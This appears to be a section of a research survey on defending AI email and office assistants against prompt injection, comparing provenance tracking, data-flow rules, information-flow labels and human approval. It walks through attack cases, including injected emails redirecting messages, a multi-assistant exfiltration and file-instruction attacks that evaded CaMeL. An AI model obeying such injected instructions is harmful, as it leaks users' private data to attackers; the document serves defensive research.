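Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give an example that no fixed allowlist can handle. In some of their office tasks, the user asks the assistant to email `lily.white@gmail.com`. In another, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but the assistant reads an injected instruction to email the same address. An allowlist that includes the address lets the attack through, and one that omits it blocks the legitimate tasks. The address's provenance, meaning where it came from, separates the two cases.

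Agent-Sentry records the origin of every argument in a tool call. A classifier trained on earlier runs examines the sequence of tools and the origins of their arguments, but not the wording of any email. If the classifier's result is inconclusive, code checks whether the recipient appeared in earlier benign runs and came from a trusted source in the current run. A language model decides any remaining cases by comparing the call with the user's request. The attack on Lily's address reaches this last stage, where the model blocks the email because the user never asked for one.

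The assistant reports where each value came from, but its reports may be wrong if an injection has already misled it. Agent-Sentry therefore checks some of them against the source text. For example, it can detect when an address supposedly typed by the user appears in an email from a stranger. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks reduce, but do not eliminate, the need to trust the assistant's reports.

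In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) trace values with a database instead. Their software stores the user's request and every tool result as rows in tables, and a policy restricts an argument to values from certain rows. In one shopping task, the user wants to buy the same T-shirt again, so the product number in the purchase must match the T-shirt's row in the order history. An advertisement in an email can't supply the number, even if it names a real product from the same shop. For Maria, a similar rule could require the recipient to match Tom's row in the staff directory.

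When a call breaks a rule, the software returns a message that names the rule and the tables the assistant may use. The assistant must then write a database query that fetches the values, so the database can trace their source without relying on the assistant's account.

### Who may read everything in the message

If Maria wants Tom to have only a date, both kinds of provenance check could still let the assistant send him the purchase contract, because his address has the right origin. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data with its source and permitted readers, and enforcing those labels when the assistant sends the data.

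Suppose a message draws on *n* items, and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of people who may read each of them. If *P* is the set of recipients, the application may send the message only if

*P* ⊆ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

Every recipient must therefore have permission to read every item. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, test this rule with a request to combine project codes from a human-resources file and a finance file about a merger. The user wants the brief to go to the chief financial officer (CFO), with a copy to the controller, who is a senior accountant. Suppose the files have these readers:

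| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Human-resources file | CFO, head of human resources |
| Finance file | CFO, controller |
| Combined brief | CFO |

Only the CFO may receive the brief, because no one else is in both sets. The controller may read the finance file but not the human-resources code, which the brief would also reveal. A company-wide allowlist would permit both recipients, and so would a rule based on the request, since the user named both.

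CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, attaches labels to individual values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it divides the work between two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program, but never sees the emails. The other reads the emails but can't call any tools. A simplified program for Maria's request might be:

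```
message = latest_email("supplier")
date = extract(message, "new delivery date")
send_email("tom@company.example", date)
```

An injection in the supplier's email can lead the second model to extract the wrong date, but it can't add a line of code that emails someone else. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

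The labels are necessary because a correct program can still use a wrong value. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the program looks for Bob's address in a chat channel and emails whatever address it finds. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a false one. Their extension, CaMeLoT, can reject such a program before it runs, which avoids starting a task that would fail halfway.

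APPA keeps one label for the whole session because a model might use anything it has read. Each new file can only shrink the set of permitted readers, so further reading never makes a refused message acceptable. This rule can be very restrictive. One of APPA's test tasks is to confirm that an employee's personnel file exists and then send a routine notice to all staff. Once the assistant has opened the file, the label no longer permits a message to all staff.

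To get around this, APPA can open a temporary branch of the session. The branch reads the private file and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the software discards everything else the branch read. The main session keeps its old label if the company has decided in advance that such answers are safe to release. That decision needs care because an injection could make the branch return a false answer, and even a yes or no reveals one bit of information.

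APPA also handles tools that read and send in a single step. One test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. APPA adds the ledger's label before checking the call, so it blocks the call before the tool reads anything. A check based only on what the assistant had already read would allow the call, because the ledger isn't yet in the session.

The table compares how these rules would treat four emails if each worked as intended and checked nothing else.

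| Proposed email | Company list | Rule for the task | Origin of the address | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date to Tom, as Maria asked | Sends | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| False payment request to Priya, from an injection | Sends | Refuses | Refuses | Sends |
| Purchase contract to Tom, from an injection | Sends | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| Order details to a new contact named in the supplier's email | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Depends on the labels |

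The false payment request passes the reader rule because it contains no private data. CaMeL and APPA can also block data from untrusted sources, which would help here, but the developer has to write that rule separately.

### What the designs guarantee

Some of these protections hold whatever the model writes, as long as certain conditions are met.

| System | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
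| Conseca | No tool call breaks the policy for the task | The policy is right |
| Data-flow constraints | Checked values come from permitted records | The rules are right and don't rely on a language model |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text adds no steps to the program | The program doesn't take its steps from a document |
| APPA | No message goes to someone outside the permitted readers without a specific approval | Labels and tool descriptions are accurate, and the checking code is correct |

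Agent-Sentry has no comparable guarantee, because its decisions depend on a trained classifier and sometimes on a language model.

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several assistants work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one assistant searched a database, another sent notifications and a third coordinated the two. Each ran CaMeL separately. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service, and hid an instruction in the database.

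The coordinating assistant put the summary, including the injected instruction, into a request to the notification assistant. The notification assistant trusted the whole request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. A plain recipient allowlist inside send_email would also have stopped the theft here, which is a good reason to keep one as a backup to the newer controls.

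### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows below don't form a ranking.

| System | Test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 computer tasks | Not measured | Not measured | −10 points |
| Agent-Sentry | 5,380 recorded runs | 100% | 3.2% | −3.6 points |
| Data-flow constraints | Four benchmarks | 30–74% | 0.2–14% | +6.5 to +12.7 points |
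| CaMeL, without reader rules | Tasks for groups of assistants | 12.9% | 0.2% | Not given here |
| APPA | 20 office workflows | 30–39.5% | 0% | At most −4.5 points |

Conseca has the least evidence on security. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email asking the assistant to forward messages about urgent security problems to `employee@work.com`. The unprotected assistant did so even when its task was only to sort email. Conseca refused to allow the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the assistant to do what urgent emails requested. The address was inside the company, so an allowlist that permitted the whole domain would have let all of these messages through. The test used only one email, which was not revised, so it can't establish an attack success rate.

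With Conseca, the assistant completed 12 of 20 tasks on average, compared with 14 without it. Most of that loss probably came from the assistant's trouble recovering from any refusal, since a simple policy that forbade only deletion lowered the average almost as much, to 12.2.

Agent-Sentry's 100% comes from how Sequeira and colleagues built the test, which includes only attacks that had already worked and honest runs that had already finished. The paper's summary reports that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of honest runs on two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. These are its best-known figures, but they are less reliable because that version had learned from the same runs it was tested on. When Sequeira and colleagues held some runs back for testing, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of honest runs.

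A comparison of Agent-Sentry with Progent, which enforces written rules on tool calls, supports the case for provenance. On the larger set of recorded runs, both systems blocked about 97% of attacks, but Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of benign runs and Progent allowed 69.2%. Sequeira and colleagues wrote Progent's rules for this test, so someone with more experience of Progent might have written better ones.

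The gain in completed tasks from data-flow constraints is surprising because security controls usually reduce task completion. Attacks distract an assistant from its task, and a specific error message can help it return. Summers and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn with the model Qwen3 235B. Stopping the run at the first violation reduced task success by 36.2 points, and a generic warning reduced it by 10.5. A specific message raised it by 6.5 points, to 61%. Attack success was about zero with all three.

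However, Summers and colleagues wrote the policies with the benchmarks' safety requirements in mind. Some rules also used a language model to detect injected text, so the zero on AgentDyn doesn't come from data tracing alone.

Results for CaMeL vary widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, switched off its data policies and tested only whether injections could add new steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun in which 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the policies off. These attacks probably changed a value the program already used, which the two-model design alone doesn't prevent. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

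Sequeira and colleagues also found this trade-off. In their test on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31% of legitimate tasks, and took about 27 seconds per run compared with 4 for Agent-Sentry. The comparison probably favours Agent-Sentry, because CaMeL had to carry out each task from scratch while Agent-Sentry only judged recordings of successful runs. Even so, an assistant that fails at about two-thirds of its tasks would be of little use to Maria.

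APPA shows that much of this loss is avoidable. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its models, it completed 88% of the office workflows. It completed 56.5% without the temporary branches and only 35% without the suggested ways around a refusal. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

No attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 runs across its two benchmarks. If the runs were independent, this would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But the runs repeat the same 44 task designs, so they test a much narrower range of situations than 1,320 independent runs would. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed the office workflows to exercise APPA's features.

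AgentDojo was left out because newer models resist its attacks without added safeguards. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injections in 160 unprotected runs, so any control tested there with that model would appear to block every attack. In LLMail-Inject, people revised their emails after each failure, but the main tests of Agent-Sentry, data-flow constraints and APPA all used prepared attacks. This difference matters most for Agent-Sentry, because an attacker who keeps trying can get past its classifier but can't add a name to a set of permitted readers.

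### Asking a person to approve

A person can decide cases that a rule can't, such as whether to trust a supplier's new contact. To do this, Maria needs to see the exact message the application will send, because the assistant's summary could contain the attacker's explanation.

The approval screen should show the full text, the attachments, and every address in plain characters, including those in CC and BCC. It should show links as text and load no images. It should also show facts the code has recorded, such as "This address came from the supplier's email" or "This message uses the purchase contract". If a rule has failed, Maria should see which one.

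In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call and expires once the application uses it. If the assistant changes the recipient or text after Maria approves, the approval no longer counts. An approval also doesn't widen the session's permissions, so the next message needs its own approval.

Conseca can instead show the user the policy before the task starts, so the user makes one decision per task. But Alice's policy would have misled her, because its stated reason described a narrower rule than its code enforced. A list of the permitted addresses would be easier for her to check than the pattern or the reason.

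People stop reading approval requests when almost all of them are harmless. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks, one of which is an attack, and the application asks Maria about every run that Agent-Sentry would block. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, she would see about 36 harmless requests for the one attack. If the application asked about every task, she would see 999, so it makes sense to let fixed rules settle the clear cases first.

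Tsai and Bagdasarian expect rules that fit the task to cause far less approval fatigue than general ones, but they haven't tested this. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Any trial would benefit from measuring the number of approvals per day and how often people catch a planted bad request.

Exemptions from approval need as much scrutiny as the approval screen, as Copilot Cowork's unapproved messages to oneself showed. According to the settings guide for Gemini CLI, Google's terminal assistant for programmers, developers can list tools that skip confirmation and tools that always require it. The second list overrides the first. A developer who adds an email tool should put it on the second list so that an exemption elsewhere can't remove the check.

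Unattended tasks also need a safe default. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, a rule that would ask the user counts as a refusal when nobody is there to answer. If this leaves an email unsent overnight, Maria can review and send it in the morning.

### Wrong labels and the work of writing rules

Information-flow control enforces the labels it is given, whether or not they are correct. If someone marks the purchase contract as readable by all staff, the assistant may send it to all staff. Kravchenko and colleagues state that APPA assumes accurate labels and tool descriptions.

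APPA treats missing labels as unknown. The assistant can keep working with an unlabelled file, but before it sends anything based on that file, an approved piece of code must determine who may read the file. If the code can't, APPA blocks the message. This lets a company start with its email tool and most sensitive files, without labelling everything at once.

APPA can also look up the members of a group address when it checks a message, so it would refuse to send the contract to a group that includes anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

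Writing the rules also takes work, and each team reduces it in a different way. Tsai and Bagdasarian added their email tool and some file commands to Conseca in less than a day. A model then wrote the policy for each request, which can take several seconds. Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft their policies from a few examples and checked the drafts by hand. Some policies were still too strict, so the model Kimi K2.5 completed fewer AgentDojo tasks.

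Agent-Sentry learns from earlier runs, so nobody has to write rules for each task, but it flags new kinds of legitimate work as suspicious. A version trained only on Sequeira and colleagues' own tasks allowed just 64.4% of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A company would need a large record of normal use before relying on such a system, and would have to retrain it as people's work changed.

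### When the right recipient is named in an email

Suppose the supplier writes that Kim has taken over Maria's account and asks her to confirm the order to Kim's address. The address comes from an untrusted email whether the message is honest or an attack, so provenance can't distinguish the two cases, and a rule that rejects every recipient found in untrusted text blocks both. CaMeLoT's rule would also reject the program that looks up Bob's address in a chat channel, even if the address were correct.

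The problem is worse when the user hands over the whole decision, for example by asking the assistant to do whatever a manager's email says. Conseca's policy model can't read that email, so it can't determine which actions to permit. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user or cleaning the email before passing it to the policy model.

Two attacks in *The LLMbda Calculus* got past CaMeL's two-model design when its data policies were off. Both used a request to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, which let the attacker choose the steps. CaMeL's designers say it is not meant to stop a similar case, in which a document directs a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that such cases remain in four independent systems and regards them as a general limit of information-flow control.

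Agent-Sentry leaves these cases to its language model, which checks for commands or claims of authority in text that should only describe something. Sequeira and colleagues admit that this check won't reliably catch a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

The assistant can't tell from any of these answers whether Kim is genuine, but Maria can find out by calling the supplier on a number she already has. The assistant should save the email as a draft and tell her that the address is new and came from the supplier's message. Her approval prevents a mistake only if she checks the address first. Once she has confirmed it, she can add Kim to the supplier's record herself, and the assistant can take the address from there for later messages.

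### Use in products in 2026

Gemini CLI has a setting that turns on Conseca, which is off by default. Google describes it as an additional layer of protection against unintended actions. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building assistants, includes an information-flow system called FIDES, and Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with it. FIDES allowed 26–35% of attacks in their office workflows, but the policies they gave it lacked several of the rules those tasks tested, such as limits on exact recipients.

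Developers can already try such controls in released software, but these examples don't show how many companies have turned them on or whether the controls have stopped a real attack.

A correct rule can also fail to take effect. Gemini CLI's documentation warns that policies stored in a project's own folder currently do nothing. It also advises against underscores in tool server names, because the policy engine can parse them incorrectly and the server's rules may then fail without warning. A correct recipient rule for a server named `company_mail`, for example, might never run. After every configuration change, someone should try to send a test email that the rules forbid.
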